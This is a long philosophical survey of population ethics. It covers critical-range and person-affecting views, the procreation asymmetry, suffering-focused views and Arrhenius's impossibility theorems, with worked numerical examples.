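A range that starts at zero has some attractive results. Adding a good life never makes an outcome worse, yet no number of people at 0.1 can be better than a population of excellent lives. Such a range can also block the mere addition argument. In the earlier version, A had 100 people at 1.0, A+ had 100 more at 0.4, and B had 200 people at 0.8. If the range runs from 0 to 0.7, A+ is not worse than A, and B is better than A+. But B is not better than A, because when c is 0.7, A is worth 30 and B is worth 20.

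A critical range weakens the Sadistic Conclusion but doesn't eliminate it. With the range from 0 to 4, adding one person at welfare −1 is no longer better than adding four people at welfare 1, but it isn't worse either.

Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, suggests a way to remove this problem. There may be a band of lives that are neither better nor worse for the people living them than never existing. If the critical range is the same band, adding good lives is always better than adding bad ones. But adding bad lives would still be neither better nor worse than adding enough people whose lives fall within the band.

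### What the gaps mean

Broome thinks there is only one critical level, which he calls the neutral level, but that its location is vague. When we add someone whose welfare is in the vague region, there is no definite answer to whether the outcome is better. His *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness* distinguishes this "soft" kind of incommensurateness from a "hard" kind that is not vagueness.

Rabinowicz defends a critical range without treating it as vagueness. He thinks one outcome is better than another if we are required to prefer it. Reasonable people can set the threshold for welcoming a new life at different points, so for many additions we may prefer either outcome, and neither is better. This answers Broome's complaint that a range is ad hoc. Broome pointed out that the usual examples of incommensurate options involve a clash of values, as when Sartre's student had to choose between looking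 after his mother and fighting for France. Adding a person involves no such clash, but people can still reasonably disagree about the threshold.

Broome also argued that vagueness rules out a definite range. The top of the range would presumably be vague, so for someone whose wellbeing is near the top, it would be unclear whether adding them makes things better but clear that it doesn't make things worse. Broome thinks this combination is impossible, because if it is unclear whether one thing is better than another, it must also be unclear whether the second is better than the first.

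Rabinowicz answers with a type of counterexample due to Erik Carlson. Two philosophers are equally good in every respect, except that the first has greater rhetorical skill. If it is unclear whether rhetorical skill counts towards being a good philosopher, it is unclear whether the first is better than the second, but it is clear that the second is not better than the first. Broome acknowledged the strength of Carlson's criticism.

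### Greedy neutrality

Many people think that creating someone with an ordinarily good life is neither good nor bad in itself. Broome (2005) calls this the intuition of neutrality and shares it, but argues in *Should We Value Population?* that we must give it up as a claim about which outcomes are better. His main objection is that such neutrality is "greedy", because it can cancel out real gains and losses.

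We can follow the argument with a range from 0 to 4 and one existing person, Ann, at welfare 20:

1. Adding Ben at 0.5 is not worse than leaving Ann alone, because 0.5 is in the range.
2. Lowering Ann to 19 and raising Ben to 2 is better still. The same two people exist, Ben gains more than Ann loses, and he is the worse off.
3. So Ann at 19 and Ben at 2 is not worse than Ann alone at 20.

But the final outcome differs from the first only in that Ann is worse off and there is an extra person at a supposedly neutral level. Broome thinks that a bad change and a neutral change should add up to a bad change. This problem can arise however large Ann's loss is. If she fell to −100, the result would still not be worse if we added 61 people at 2. Adding people can also stop a gain from making the outcome better. If Ann rises from 20 to 100 but we also add 41 people at 2, the result is not better.

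Broome, in *Climate Change and Population Ethics*, thinks this makes the intuition useless for the decisions where we rely on it most. He cites an estimate that, in a pessimistic scenario, climate change will kill about 7 million people a year in 2100. It will also change the number of people who ever live, probably by a large amount, since a few extra people now usually means extra people in every later generation. We usually ignore that second effect because we assume it is neutral. If neutrality is greedy, the change in population could cancel out the deaths, and we might have to conclude that climate change is not bad overall, which Broome finds absurd.

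Rabinowicz replies that "neutral" can mean two things. A change might leave the value of the world exactly as it was, in which case it couldn't cancel anything. Or it might make the world neither better nor worse, which is all that the intuition originally claimed. This second meaning doesn't imply that we can ignore the change when other things also happen. It saves the intuition from contradiction but gives up the intuition's main practical benefit, which was that we could leave population out of our calculations.

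His other reply is that Broome's own theory is just as greedy. Suppose Adam and Eve live at 30 and 40 in one outcome, while in another they and 100 more people all live at 3. With c at 1, the values are 68 and 204, so the second outcome is better. With c at 3, they are 64 and 0, so the first is better. If the neutral level is vague between 1 and 3, neither outcome is definitely better. Broome accepts this and replies that he never offered vagueness as an account of neutrality. Even so, Broome's theory may also be unable to establish that climate change is bad, so the climate example gives little reason to prefer a vague level to a range.

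### A sharper version of the objection

Thornley shows that even lives with nothing bad in them can cancel out enormous differences in welfare. Suppose a life at 1 contains a little happiness and no suffering. If c is 4, a population of a million people at 100 and 67 million people at 1 has a value of −105 million, while a million people at −100 have a value of −104 million. So on a range from 0 to 4, a population with a million wonderful lives and no suffering is not better than a million lives of torment. This is much harder to accept than the case of Ann and Ben, and appealing to two senses of "neutral" doesn't make it more plausible. A single critical level of 4 is even worse, because it ranks the population in torment higher.

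The edges of the range also cause problems. No number of lives at 3.99 is better than one life at 4.01, because with c at 4 the single life has positive value and the others have negative value. Yet each of those lives might contain only a moment's less happiness. Critical ranges also can't leave two populations of the same size unranked, because changing c changes both values by the same amount. But it may be just as hard to compare a life of great joys and great suffering with a quiet, drab one.

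In Thornley's alternative, the imprecision lies within each life. Goods such as happiness and bads such as suffering are measured separately, and there is often no exact rate at which one makes up for the other. A child may find that eating a hundred peas to get a bowl of jelly is neither better nor worse than going without both, and this may still be true with ninety-nine peas. On this view, adding a life with some happiness and nothing bad always makes an outcome better, while adding a life with a great deal of both happiness and suffering may make it neither better nor worse. The drawback is that enough lives with only slight pleasures can again be better than a population of excellent ones.

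Broome thinks the intuition of neutrality might survive as a claim about what we are responsible for. A couple may do nothing wrong by deciding not to have a child, even if having one would make the world better. Similarly, he thinks we might be entitled to ignore climate change's effect on the size of the population, even though that effect makes the world much better or much worse.

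## Person-affecting views and the asymmetry between misery and happiness

Broome concluded that we must give up the intuition of neutrality as a claim about which outcomes are better. Person-affecting views try to keep it, at least for happy lives. The best-known statement of the intuition is Jan Narveson's from 1973: "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." In *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley traces many of these views to two claims. The first is that one outcome can't be better than another unless it is better for someone. The second is that existing can't be better for a person than never existing. If it were, never existing would have been worse for that person, but then there would have been nobody to be worse off.

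Ordinary practice seems to fit the slogan. Frick (2014), in *'Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People'*, quotes Broome's observation that when we judge the value of a safer road, we routinely leave out the descendants of the people it saves, although their combined welfare is usually much greater than that of the people saved.

### Whose welfare counts

Presentism is the view that only the welfare of people alive now matters. Greaves objects that it implies that a future population's having blissful lives would be no better than its having hellish ones. A machine whose objective covered only present people would also rank these two outcomes equally.

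Actualism counts only people who will actually live at some time, so what we ought to do can depend on what we actually do. In one of Frick's cases, we must create either J, who will live in agony for 25 years, or K, who will live in agony for 50. Creating J seems less bad. But if we create J, only J's suffering counts, and we should have created K instead, because that would not have been bad for J. By the same reasoning, if we create K, we should have created J, so either choice is wrong.

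Necessitarianism counts only people who will exist whichever option we choose. It treats futures A and B as equally good, because the ten people who live in both have welfare 8 in each. If C is also available, nobody exists in all three futures, so the view gives no basis for choosing among them. Adding a third option can also reverse the ranking of the first two. Suppose Xavier has welfare 10 in one outcome and 9 in another, while Yasmin has 1 in the first and 50 in the second. The second outcome is better. If we add an option in which Yasmin never exists, her welfare stops counting and the first outcome is better by one unit.

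Complaint-based views don't sort people into those who count and those who don't. In Meacham, in *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations*, the measure is how far each person falls short of the best life that person could have had:

harm of an outcome = the sum, over everyone who exists in it, of (best available welfare − actual welfare)

An option is permissible if no other option does less harm. When the same people exist whatever we choose, this amounts to maximising total welfare, because each person's best available welfare is fixed. When the population varies, people who never exist have no complaint. The ten people in A have a welfare of 8 in every future that contains them, and the ten newcomers in B and the thirty people in C could not have had any other life. None of the three futures does any harm, so all are permissible.

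### Different children, and a way to pair them

The non-identity problem shows that that verdict is too lenient. In Parfit's case of the 14-year-old girl, suppose the child she has now would live at 5 and the child she could have later would live at 10. They are different children, and each would have the best life available to that child, so having the first child does no harm. By the same reasoning, Depletion harms no one.

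Frick compares a woman who could have a happier child by waiting to conceive with a woman who is already pregnant and could, with almost no sacrifice, make her child very happy instead of moderately happy. The pregnant woman has a strong reason to act, and most people think the other woman's reason to wait is about as strong. Parfit went further and held that two such choices are morally equivalent if their overall effects are the same. However, only the pregnant woman can make things worse for a particular child.

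Meacham's answer is to change how we match people across outcomes. He borrows from the philosopher David Lewis, who analysed what could have happened to a person in terms of a "counterpart", a similar person in another possible world. Meacham's rules for choosing counterparts are roughly these:

1. Nobody has more than one counterpart in another outcome, and no two people share one.
2. People who already exist when we choose keep their own identities.
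3. As many people as possible have counterparts.
4. If several pairings remain, we use the one that gives the outcome we are assessing the least harm.

The girl's two possible children are now counterparts, so having the first does 5 units of harm and she ought to wait. The device also changes the verdicts on our three futures, if nobody in them exists yet:

| Futures available | Harm in A | Harm in B | Harm in C |
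|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | 0 | – |
| A and C | 0 | – | 40 |
| B and C | – | 10 | 40 |
| All three | 0 | 10 | 40 |

In C, ten people each fall 4 short because their counterparts are at 8. In B, the ten people at 3 fall short only when C is available, because their counterparts in C are at 4. The view also avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. If we could create ten people at 100 but instead create any number at 1, we do 990 units of harm, because ten of them each fall 99 short.

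These results are attractive, but the pairing weakens the view's original rationale. The later child would be a different person from the earlier one, so waiting is not better for anybody. Meacham concedes that one could reasonably call the result "person-affecting-ish".

### Rankings that shift or run in cycles

Oddly, option B in the table is permissible when A is the only alternative but impermissible when C is also available, even though C does more harm than either. The same thing happens in a simpler case. If a couple can either have a child at welfare level 5 or have no child, both choices are permissible. If they could also give that child a life at level 10, having no child is still permissible, but having the child at level 5 is not. Greaves reports the objection that a very good life can count as one to avoid merely because it could have been better.

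Meacham replies with a version of the mere addition argument. Outcome 1 has ten people at welfare level 10. Outcome 2 adds ten people at level 5, and Outcome 3 has twenty people at level 9. When only two outcomes are available, many people would permit either Outcome 1 or Outcome 2, require Outcome 3 over Outcome 2, and require Outcome 1 over Outcome 3. No theory can give all three verdicts, always permit at least one option, and keep its verdict on each pair the same regardless of what else is available. Meacham's view gives all three verdicts and selects Outcome 1 when all three outcomes are available. This is a good reply to anyone who shares the three judgements, but a defender of the total view rejects the first and third.

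The available options also matter in ordinary morality. Suppose you could save a drowning stranger, but only by losing a leg. Many people think you may either save the stranger or keep your leg. If you could save two strangers by losing a leg, you may still save neither, but you may not lose the leg and save only one. The example shows that whether an act is permissible can depend on the alternatives, but it is much weaker evidence that the alternatives can affect which of two outcomes is better.

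Comparing outcomes two at a time can also produce a cycle. Suppose we count only people who exist in both outcomes.

| Outcome | Ann | Bob | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 1 | – |
| Y | – | 2 | 1 |
| Z | 1 | – | 2 |

Only Bob exists in both X and Y, and he is better off in Y, so Y is better than X. Only Cat exists in both Y and Z, and she is better off in Z, so Z is better than Y. Only Ann exists in both Z and X, and she is better off in X, so X is better than Z, which completes a cycle. On a complaint-based view that considers all three outcomes together, each contains one unit of harm, so any of them is permissible. If none of the three people exists yet, Meacham's pairing removes the cycle, because it matches the person at welfare level 2 in each outcome with the person at level 2 in the others.

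### Why misery might count when happiness does not

Full neutrality would mean that creating a life of torment is no worse than creating nobody. Most defenders of person-affecting views therefore accept the procreation asymmetry, on which there is a strong reason not to create a miserable life but no reason to create a happy one just because it would be happy. Meacham gets this result by treating non-existence as welfare of 0 when working out the best life someone could have had. Someone created with welfare of −5 then has a complaint of 5 and someone created with welfare of 5 has none, so creating both is wrong if we could create neither.

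It is harder to say why the two cases should differ. The philosopher Jeff McMahan argues that a life can be good or bad for the person living it without being better or worse for that person than never existing. But if the badness of a life is a reason not to start it, its goodness seems to be a reason to start it.

Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, consider Frick's answer more plausible than earlier ones. Frick starts from promises. We have a reason not to make a promise we can't keep, but no reason to make one merely because we could keep it. Similarly, lacking a working oxygen mask is a reason not to climb Everest, but having one is not a reason to climb it. Frick thinks our reasons to make people happy also depend on a condition, namely that the people exist. He expresses the reason that governs procreation like this:

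I have a reason to (if I create a person, make that person's life worth living)

The reason applies to everything inside the brackets, so I can comply either by creating someone and giving them a life worth living or by creating nobody. If a child's life would be miserable whatever I did, I could comply only by not creating the child, so I have a reason not to. If the child would be happy, I could comply either way, so the reason does not favour creating it. Once the child exists, I can comply only by making its life worth living. The brackets matter because "if I create a person, I have a reason to make their life worth living" would give me no reason until I had already created the miserable child. Frick adds a separate Selection Requirement for choices between possible children.

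Frick acknowledges that this structure is asymmetrical by design, so he argues separately that we have no reason to create happy people. On his account, happiness matters because people matter, and people matter because of properties such as the capacity to choose their own ends. Someone who never exists has no properties, so the absence of that person's happiness is not a moral concern.

Aaron (2022) rejects both the argument and the analogies, though Aaron (2023), in *A Less Bad Theory of the Procreation Asymmetry and the Non-Identity Problem*, defends the asymmetry on other grounds. The online essay *Against Conditional Beneficence* argues that Frick conflates two distinctions between kinds of reasons. Frick's argument does establish that nobody misses out when we fail to create a happy person, but it doesn't follow that the happiness of someone we do create is no reason to create them.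 The promise analogy doesn't show this either, because keeping a promise has no obvious value beyond honouring the claim the promise created, whereas a happy life is good for the person who lives it.

In *Asymmetries in the Value of Existence*, Nebel tries to explain how a miserable life could be worse for someone than not existing, even though a happy life is not better. He does this by generalising from an asymmetry in the value of early death.

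The asymmetry also needs a rule for choices that would create both happy and miserable people. *Population Ethics* describes a world where nearly everyone has an excellent life but a few people have a disease that makes their lives not worth living. If happy lives count for nothing, an empty world is better than this one. Thornley distinguishes three responses. "Very hard" views never let us create happy people if doing so also creates a miserable person or harms anyone else. "Hard" views let the happiness of new people make up for the misery of other new people, but not for harm to anyone else. "Soft" views let it make up for both. None of these views ever requires us to create happy people.

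Pummer, in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, similarly proposes that suffering gives us a reason that can require us not to create a life, while happiness gives us one that can only permit creating it. This avoids the conclusion that having children is nearly always wrong. Meacham suggests judging harm by a child's expected welfare, so that a small risk of misery does not rule out having a child who will probably be happy. But even soft views would let someone refuse to scratch a finger when the scratch was the only way to ensure that humanity had a wonderful future.

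### The fission dilemma

Thornley accepts that person-affecting views mostly avoid the total view's worst implications in the usual cases, but argues that the same problems return if people can divide. Suppose surgeons could split Anna's brain and put each half into an exact replica of her body. The two people, Lefty and Righty, would both share her psychology, and her stream of consciousness would continue unbroken into each. The table gives the welfare in each stretch of life.

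| Option | Anna before any split | Lefty | Righty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Split | 80 | – | – |
| Split A | 70 | 100 | 100 |
| Split B | 10 | 90 | 10 |
| Split C | 10 | 60 | 60 |

People who hold a person-affecting view have to decide whether Lefty and Righty are "extra" people, whose happiness gives us no reason to create them. Thornley works through the possible answers.

1. If both are extra, hard views require No Split over Split A, because Anna's own stretch is worth 80 instead of 70. But Split A seems better for Anna. She would plainly gain if only Lefty survived, and it is hard to see how having Righty survive as well could turn that gain into a loss.
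2. Perhaps only one of them is extra. But the two halves of the brain could be exactly alike, and then nothing would make it Lefty instead of Righty.
3. Each might count for half. Split C is then worth 10 + 30 + 30 = 70, so hard views again require No Split. Yet Split B is better for Anna than No Split, since Lefty alone would bring her to 100 and Righty takes nothing away. Split C is better still, with a higher total shared equally between the branches. By transitivity, Split C is better for Anna than No Split.
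4. If neither is extra, their welfare counts in full, and the total view's problems return. Suppose ten people could each live at 100, or each split at once into 2,000 people at 0.1. Splitting raises the total from 1,000 to 2,000, so a view that adds up welfare and tells us to do what is best requires it.

The first three answers seem to go against Anna's interests, which a person-affecting view should not do. The fourth leads to something very like the Repugnant Conclusion.

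A defender might accept the fourth answer and blame the method of adding up welfare. Thornley replies that a view that counts everyone could also use any better method of combining welfare. Or the defender might say that splitting is at least good for the ten original people, since each of them continues in 2,000 lives. Thornley answers that everyone living one of those drab lives is continuous with somebody who could have had a wonderful one, which if anything makes the result worse.

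The case also has a parallel within a single life. Adding up welfare over a lifetime implies that a long enough life of slight pleasures is better than a short and splendid one, and both kinds of view face that problem. The dilemma therefore seriously weakens the argument for using person-affecting views to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, though it is a weaker objection to those who accept Narveson's slogan for its own sake.

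### Can happiness make up for misery?

Suffering-focused views are more radical than hard and soft views, on which happiness can outweigh some suffering. Knutsson holds that one person's happiness can never make up for another's misery. Suppose we could raise the welfare of a billion people from 99.8 to 100 by creating a million people at −100. This would add 200 million and subtract 100 million, so on the total view we should do it. Knutsson considers this kind of trade immoral because the people in torment get nothing from the others' slightly greater bliss.

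Clark Wolf's theory, which Knutsson thinks may be the best in the field, ranks outcomes by how much misery they contain and uses other considerations only to break ties. David Benatar argues that coming into existence is a great harm and that we may be deceiving ourselves about how well our lives go. He adds that nobody can consent to being born and that parents can't have a child for that child's own sake.

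Christoph Fehige argues that satisfying a preference only prevents a frustration. On his view, a life in which every preference is satisfied is no better than no life at all, and a single frustrated preference makes a life slightly bad. He compares the fully satisfied life to a barrel filled to the rim. Taking out one glass leaves it less full, but nothing could make it fuller. Knutsson likewise denies that there is any positive welfare. If he is right, the scale stops at zero, so nobody could live at 8, 4 or 3 as in our three futures, and the best population is an empty one.

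Timothy Sprigge thought it absurd to conclude that having children is almost bound to be wrong. Knutsson agrees with Hermann Vetter that an ethical theory can be acceptable without permitting people to have children. That is a fair reply to an appeal to common belief. Denying that welfare can be positive is harder to defend. A woman who is already content can be delighted by a piece of music, and her life seems to go better for it even though the music relieved no distress. The barrel analogy doesn't settle the matter, because the barrel has a rim only if one assumes that nothing is better than the absence of frustration.

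This objection doesn't refute the narrower claim that happiness is good but can't compensate for someone else's misery. That claim still has implications that are hard to accept. Every generation includes some unhappy people, as Huemer observed, so a ranking that gives priority to avoiding misery places an empty world above any realistic future. If mild pains count as misery too, one extra headache outweighs any number of happy lives.

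### Doing without a complete ranking

Narveson also wrote that morality is about how we treat "whatever people there are", and that preferring a larger or smaller population is "a matter of taste". David Heyd has defended the view that two outcomes are incomparable if different people exist in them, while Ralf Bader has argued that they are incomparable if the number of people differs. Greaves objects that these views leave far too many outcomes unranked. If adding one person would turn everyone else's life from bliss into hell, the result would obviously be worse, but both views imply that the two outcomes are incomparable.

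A more modest position does not try to rank every population. For people who will exist whatever we do, we can ask what best serves their interests. When our choice determines who will exist, it also determines which interests there will be, and there may be no single correct way to count them. On this view, we have duties to people who exist or are sure to exist, and we must respect certain limits when we create others.

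Common views about parenthood already work this way. A couple may have no children, or eight if they can look after them. They may not abandon a child, knowingly create one whose life will be miserable, or have a less happy child when they could easily have a happier one instead. They should wait three months to have a child if that would spare the child a serious illness, but if they would have to wait fifteen years, wanting a child now may be reason enough not to.

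These limits give little guidance when the stakes are high on both sides. In the choice between Conservation and Depletion, a rule against carelessness doesn't determine how much earlier generations should give up for later ones. A defender can add that the duty grows with the difference in later people's welfare, but must then weigh one group's sacrifices against better lives for people who might never exist. That requires ranking some outcomes with different populations, but not all of them.

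## Impossibility theorems and which condition to give up

Every rule examined so far has at least one implication that many people reject. Gustaf Arrhenius proved six theorems which suggest that a cleverer rule would not avoid this problem. Each theorem takes a few conditions that any acceptable ranking of populations seems bound to meet, and shows that no ranking can meet them all. We therefore have to decide which condition to give up.

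### A proof in four steps

The second of the six theorems uses four conditions, which Thornley, in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology (Independently of Finite Fine-Grainedness)*, sets out formally. In words, they are:

- Quality: some population of excellent lives is at least as good as any population of lives barely worth living, however large.
- Dominance Addition: if we make everyone in an equal population better off and also add people with lives worth living, the result is not worse.
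- Inequality Aversion: take any three welfare levels and any number of people at the highest. For some number of people at the lowest level, it would be at least as good if everyone in both groups lived at the middle level.
- Egalitarian Dominance: if two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first lives at one level that is higher than anybody's in the second, the first is better.

Dominance Addition also covers unequal populations, but the proof needs only the equal case. Let 100 and 101 be excellent levels, and let 1, 2 and 3 be levels barely worth living. Suppose 1,000 people at 100 form a population of the kind Quality guarantees exists. We compare four populations, where m is a number we will choose later.

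| Population | People and welfare |
|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 at 100 |
| Expanded | 1,000 at 101, and m others at 1 |
| Levelled | 1,000 + m at 2 |
| Raised | 1,000 + m at 3 |

1. Expanded is not worse than Start, by Dominance Addition. This holds whatever m is.
2. Levelled is at least as good as Expanded, by Inequality Aversion, if we make m large enough. On the total view 99,000 is enough, because both populations then have a total of 200,000. Another rule might need billions, but some number has to do.
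3. Raised is better than Levelled, by Egalitarian Dominance.
4. Start is at least as good as Raised, by Quality, which covers populations of every size at level 3.

In reverse order, the last three steps are that Start is at least as good as Raised, Raised is better than Levelled, and Levelled is at least as good as Expanded. If the ranking is transitive, Start is better than Expanded, which contradicts step 1.

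Huemer went through similar changes to argue for the Repugnant Conclusion, but these premises are weaker. The addition only has to be no worse, and the levelling only has to be acceptable for some number of badly off people. Each of the main rules breaks one of the four conditions:

| Rule | Condition it breaks |
|---|---|
| Total view | Quality |
| Average view | Dominance Addition |
| Variable-value view (average × g) | Dominance Addition |
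| Rank-discounted utilitarianism | Dominance Addition |
| Critical level of 4 | Dominance Addition |
| Sider's Geometrism | Inequality Aversion |

When m is 99,000, for example, average welfare falls from 100 in Start to 2 in Expanded. Parfit gave up Inequality Aversion when he refused to level down the best lives. The Saturation View also gives it up, because levelling down can destroy variety.

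### The theorem of 2000

Many philosophers are willing to give up Dominance Addition, since they already doubt that adding people with very low welfare is harmless. Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, shows that this doesn't solve the problem. He replaces the condition with others that the average and critical-level views were supposed to respect. His theorem has three principles:

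- The Dominance Principle: if A and B are the same size and "every person in A has higher welfare than any person in B", A is better.
- The Addition Principle: if it is bad to add people "all with welfare lower than the original people", it is "at least as bad to add a greater number" whose welfare is lower still.
- The Minimal Non-Extreme Priority Principle: for some number n, it is at least as good to add n excellent lives plus "a single person with slightly negative welfare" as to add n + 1 lives of "very low positive welfare".

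It also has three conclusions to avoid: the Repugnant Conclusion, the Sadistic Conclusion, and the Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion. The last is that "a population with perfect equality can be worse" than an equally large one with inequality and lower average welfare.

No complete, transitive ranking satisfies all three principles and avoids all three conclusions. To see why, let levels 1 to 4 be very low, and suppose that 1,000 people at 100 are at least as good as any number of people at those levels. Suppose also that ten excellent lives are enough to make up for one slightly bad life. In the following list, each population is at least as good as the next:

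1. 100,010 people at 2
2. 1,010 people at 100, and 99,000 at 1
3. 1,010 people at 100, and one at −1
4. 1,000 people at 100, and 11 at 4
5. 1,000 people at 100, and 99,010 at 3

The first population is equal and has a slightly higher average than the second, so ranking it lower would be anti-egalitarian. Ranking the second below the third would be sadistic, because it would mean preferring one bad life to 99,000 good ones. The third is at least as good as the fourth by Minimal Non-Extreme Priority.

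The fourth population cannot be worse than the fifth. The original population of 1,000 people at 100 is at least as good as one of 100,010 people at 4. That population is at least as good as the fifth, which is the same size but unequal, with a lower average of about 3.97. So adding 99,010 people at 3 to the original thousand, which produces the fifth population, is no improvement. Suppose the fourth population, which adds 11 people at 4 instead, were worse than the fifth. It would then also be worse than the original, so adding the 11 people would be bad. But by the Addition Principle, adding the 99,010 people at 3 would be at least as bad, which contradicts the supposition that the fourth population is worse than the fifth.

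It follows that the first population is at least as good as the fifth. But the two populations are the same size, and everyone in the fifth is better off than everyone in the first, so by the Dominance Principle the fifth is better.

Minimal Non-Extreme Priority is there to exclude maximin, which ranks populations by their worst-off member. Maximin satisfies every other condition on the list, but it lets one slightly bad life outweigh any gain to any number of other people.

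The Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion involves averages, so this theorem requires a welfare scale on which gains and losses are comparable. Arrhenius makes much weaker assumptions about measurement in *An Impossibility Theorem in Population Axiology with Weak Ordering Assumptions*.

Accepting the Repugnant Conclusion doesn't avoid the later theorems either. The sixth, in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (2011), uses a condition only slightly stronger than avoiding the Very Repugnant Conclusion. It requires that, for some number of terrible lives, adding enough excellent lives to any population is at least as good as adding those terrible lives and any number of barely good ones. The total view violates this condition too. According to the summary table in *Reconstructing Arrhenius*, Egalitarian Dominance is the only condition all six theorems share, and it is also the hardest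 to deny.

### Incomplete and cyclic rankings

The four-step proof does not assume that the ranking covers every pair of populations, so an incomplete ranking helps only if we also weaken Quality. The weaker condition says that no number of barely good lives is better than Start, although some numbers may be unranked against it. A critical range from 0 to 4 satisfies this condition. When m is 99,000, Raised is worth more than Start if the critical level is 0 and less if it is 4. Raised is therefore not better than Start, even though Raised is better than Expanded and Expanded is not worse than Start.

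Arrhenius acknowledges that his 2000 theorem needs completeness, but he refers to another of his theorems that doesn't. He also doubts that gaps in the ranking are justified when we compare populations by welfare alone. Even if liberty and welfare can't be weighed against each other, that wouldn't explain a gap between two populations that are equal in liberty. If we can compare one person's welfare with another's, he sees no obvious reason why excellent lives should be incomparable with barely good ones. Rabinowicz's idea that people may reasonably differ about when to welcome a new life is one possible reason, but it brings back the problem of greedy neutrality.

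Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin reject transitivity instead. One could then accept every step of the proof and conclude that the ranking is circular. Suppose we agree with Huemer that Expanded is better than Start. An agent who pays a little for each improvement, and is willing to swap when the alternative is at least as good, can move from Start to Expanded, Levelled, Raised and back to Start, and end up poorer. Meacham's person-affecting view avoids such circles, but it doesn't provide a single ranking of outcomes.

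### Lexical rules

Inequality Aversion is less compelling if some lives contain goods of a different kind from others. The philosopher Roger Crisp imagines a soul choosing between the life of the composer Joseph Haydn and the life of an oyster, which has mild, constant pleasure and can last as long as the soul likes. Many people think each extra day makes the oyster's life slightly better, but that no number of days makes it as good as Haydn's.

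A lexical rule represents this by giving each life two numbers, one for higher goods such as autonomy, love and meaning, and one for lower goods such as sensual pleasure. It compares the first numbers and uses the second only to break ties, as a dictionary orders words by their first letter, then by their second. If Haydn's life is (5, 0) and a long oyster life is (0, 100), a billion oyster lives add up to (0, 100 billion), and one life like Haydn's is still better.

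Lexical Totalism is Thornley's name for the version that adds up each number separately. It avoids the Repugnant Conclusion if excellent lives contain higher goods and barely good lives don't. It violates Inequality Aversion, because no number of oysters living 100 years instead of 99 can make up for the loss of Haydn's life. But given this example, Inequality Aversion no longer looks like a condition a good rule must satisfy.

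Arrhenius defends Inequality Aversion by deriving it from Non-Elitism, which allows only slight losses. Under Non-Elitism, a slight drop for one person leaves the outcome at least as good overall if enough worse-off people rise to that person's new level. Suppose ten are enough each time, and start with one person at 4 and 120 at 1. The person at 4 can drop to 3 if ten people rise from 1 to 3. Each of those eleven people can then drop to 2 if ten more rise from 1 to 2. The result is 121 people at 2, which is at least as good as the starting population.

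This derivation works only if a finite series of slight steps connects any two welfare levels, an assumption known as Finite Fine-Grainedness. Teruji Thomas and Erik Carlson pointed out that all six theorems depend on it, either for their proofs or for the plausibility of their conditions. The assumption is false under Lexical Totalism, where no number of lost oyster days adds up to a loss of autonomy.

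The assumption is plausible, since autonomy, love and meaning seem to come in degrees. In defence of lexical rules, Jacob Nebel suggests that what matters most may be whether a life is meaningful at all, even if the boundary is vague. James Griffin and Carlson suggest that a very good life might need several goods together, so that a life missing one of them is markedly worse.

A lexical rule needs a large jump somewhere. In his thesis, Thornley shows that under such rules, either a single good life is better than any number of lives that are only slightly worse, or populations of such lives are often incomparable. Budolfson and Spears point out that a rule of this kind can favor giving one person an extra minute of opera over sparing everyone else a life of severe intestinal pain. A defender could count severe pain as a higher bad, so that opera doesn't automatically outweigh it, but would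 then have to say where pain becomes severe.

Thornley argues that the alternative, on which enough good lives can always outweigh any population, also faces a dilemma. Either the boundary between lives worth adding and lives worth avoiding is sharp, so that an extra two hangnails' worth of pain can move a long life across it, or some populations are neither worse than a heavenly one nor better than a hellish one. He finds these consequences about as implausible as those of lexical views, so sharp boundaries alone don't favour the total view.

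### The contradiction returns under risk

Real choices never guarantee a particular population. A government that makes childcare cheaper can't know exactly who will be born as a result, so a useful ranking has to cover risky options. Thornley uses risky options to rebuild the theorems without Finite Fine-Grainedness. Even if no series of slight steps leads from a life with autonomy to a life without it, the risk of losing autonomy can increase in slight steps.

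His condition, Risky Non-Elitism, requires that some tiny increase in one person's risk of dropping from one welfare level to the next can be worth accepting if enough worse-off people gain. We can choose the increase, provided that a whole number of such increases adds up to certainty. Suppose an increase of one in a million is small enough, and that a thousand people gaining some pleasure would make up for it. Then:

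1. Raise one person's risk of losing autonomy from 0 to one in a million, and benefit a thousand people. The result is at least as good.
2. Raise the risk to two in a million, and benefit another thousand.
3. After a million steps, the person is certain to lose autonomy and a billion people have gained.

By transitivity, the final population is at least as good as the initial one. Repeating the argument for each gap between welfare levels yields ordinary Non-Elitism, and therefore Inequality Aversion. The four-step contradiction follows as before.

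The increase could be far smaller than one in a million. Thornley considers a risk of 10⁻¹⁰⁰. A coin with that chance of landing heads, tossed a million times every millisecond since the Big Bang, would still have less than a 10⁻⁷³ chance of having landed heads even once. Lexical Totalism, extended to expected values, forbids imposing even that risk on one person's autonomy, however much pleasure others would gain.

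Defenders of lexical rules can't stop the argument just by ignoring risks close to zero. Risky Non-Elitism applies whatever the person's risk already is, so this blocks only the first steps. They must also accept that at some existing level of risk, a further increase of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ becomes impossible to make up for. This is a serious problem, and it makes lexical rules much less attractive for guiding action than for comparing outcomes that are certain.

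### Denying that happiness offsets misery

Under Minimal Non-Extreme Priority, enough extra happiness for some people can make up for one slightly bad life. Knutsson, who rejects such trades, notes that the last four of Arrhenius's six theorems rely on them. He calls those theorems "non-issues" because, in his view, nobody should have wanted all their conditions to hold.

Rejecting the trades doesn't answer the second theorem, because nobody in it has a bad life at any stage. So Start, Expanded, Levelled and Raised all tie on Wolf's ranking by misery. Any principle Wolf uses to break the tie must violate one of the four conditions or leave the populations unranked. Knutsson avoids the theorem only through his more controversial claim that there is no positive welfare, and therefore no excellent lives.

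### Avoiding both conclusions

Sakamoto (2022), in *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions*, looks for the axiom that is least bad to drop. He wants a ranking that avoids both conclusions, is impartial, respects strong Pareto, allows transfers from better-off to worse-off people, and is continuous, so that tiny changes in welfare don't cause a jump in a population's ranking.

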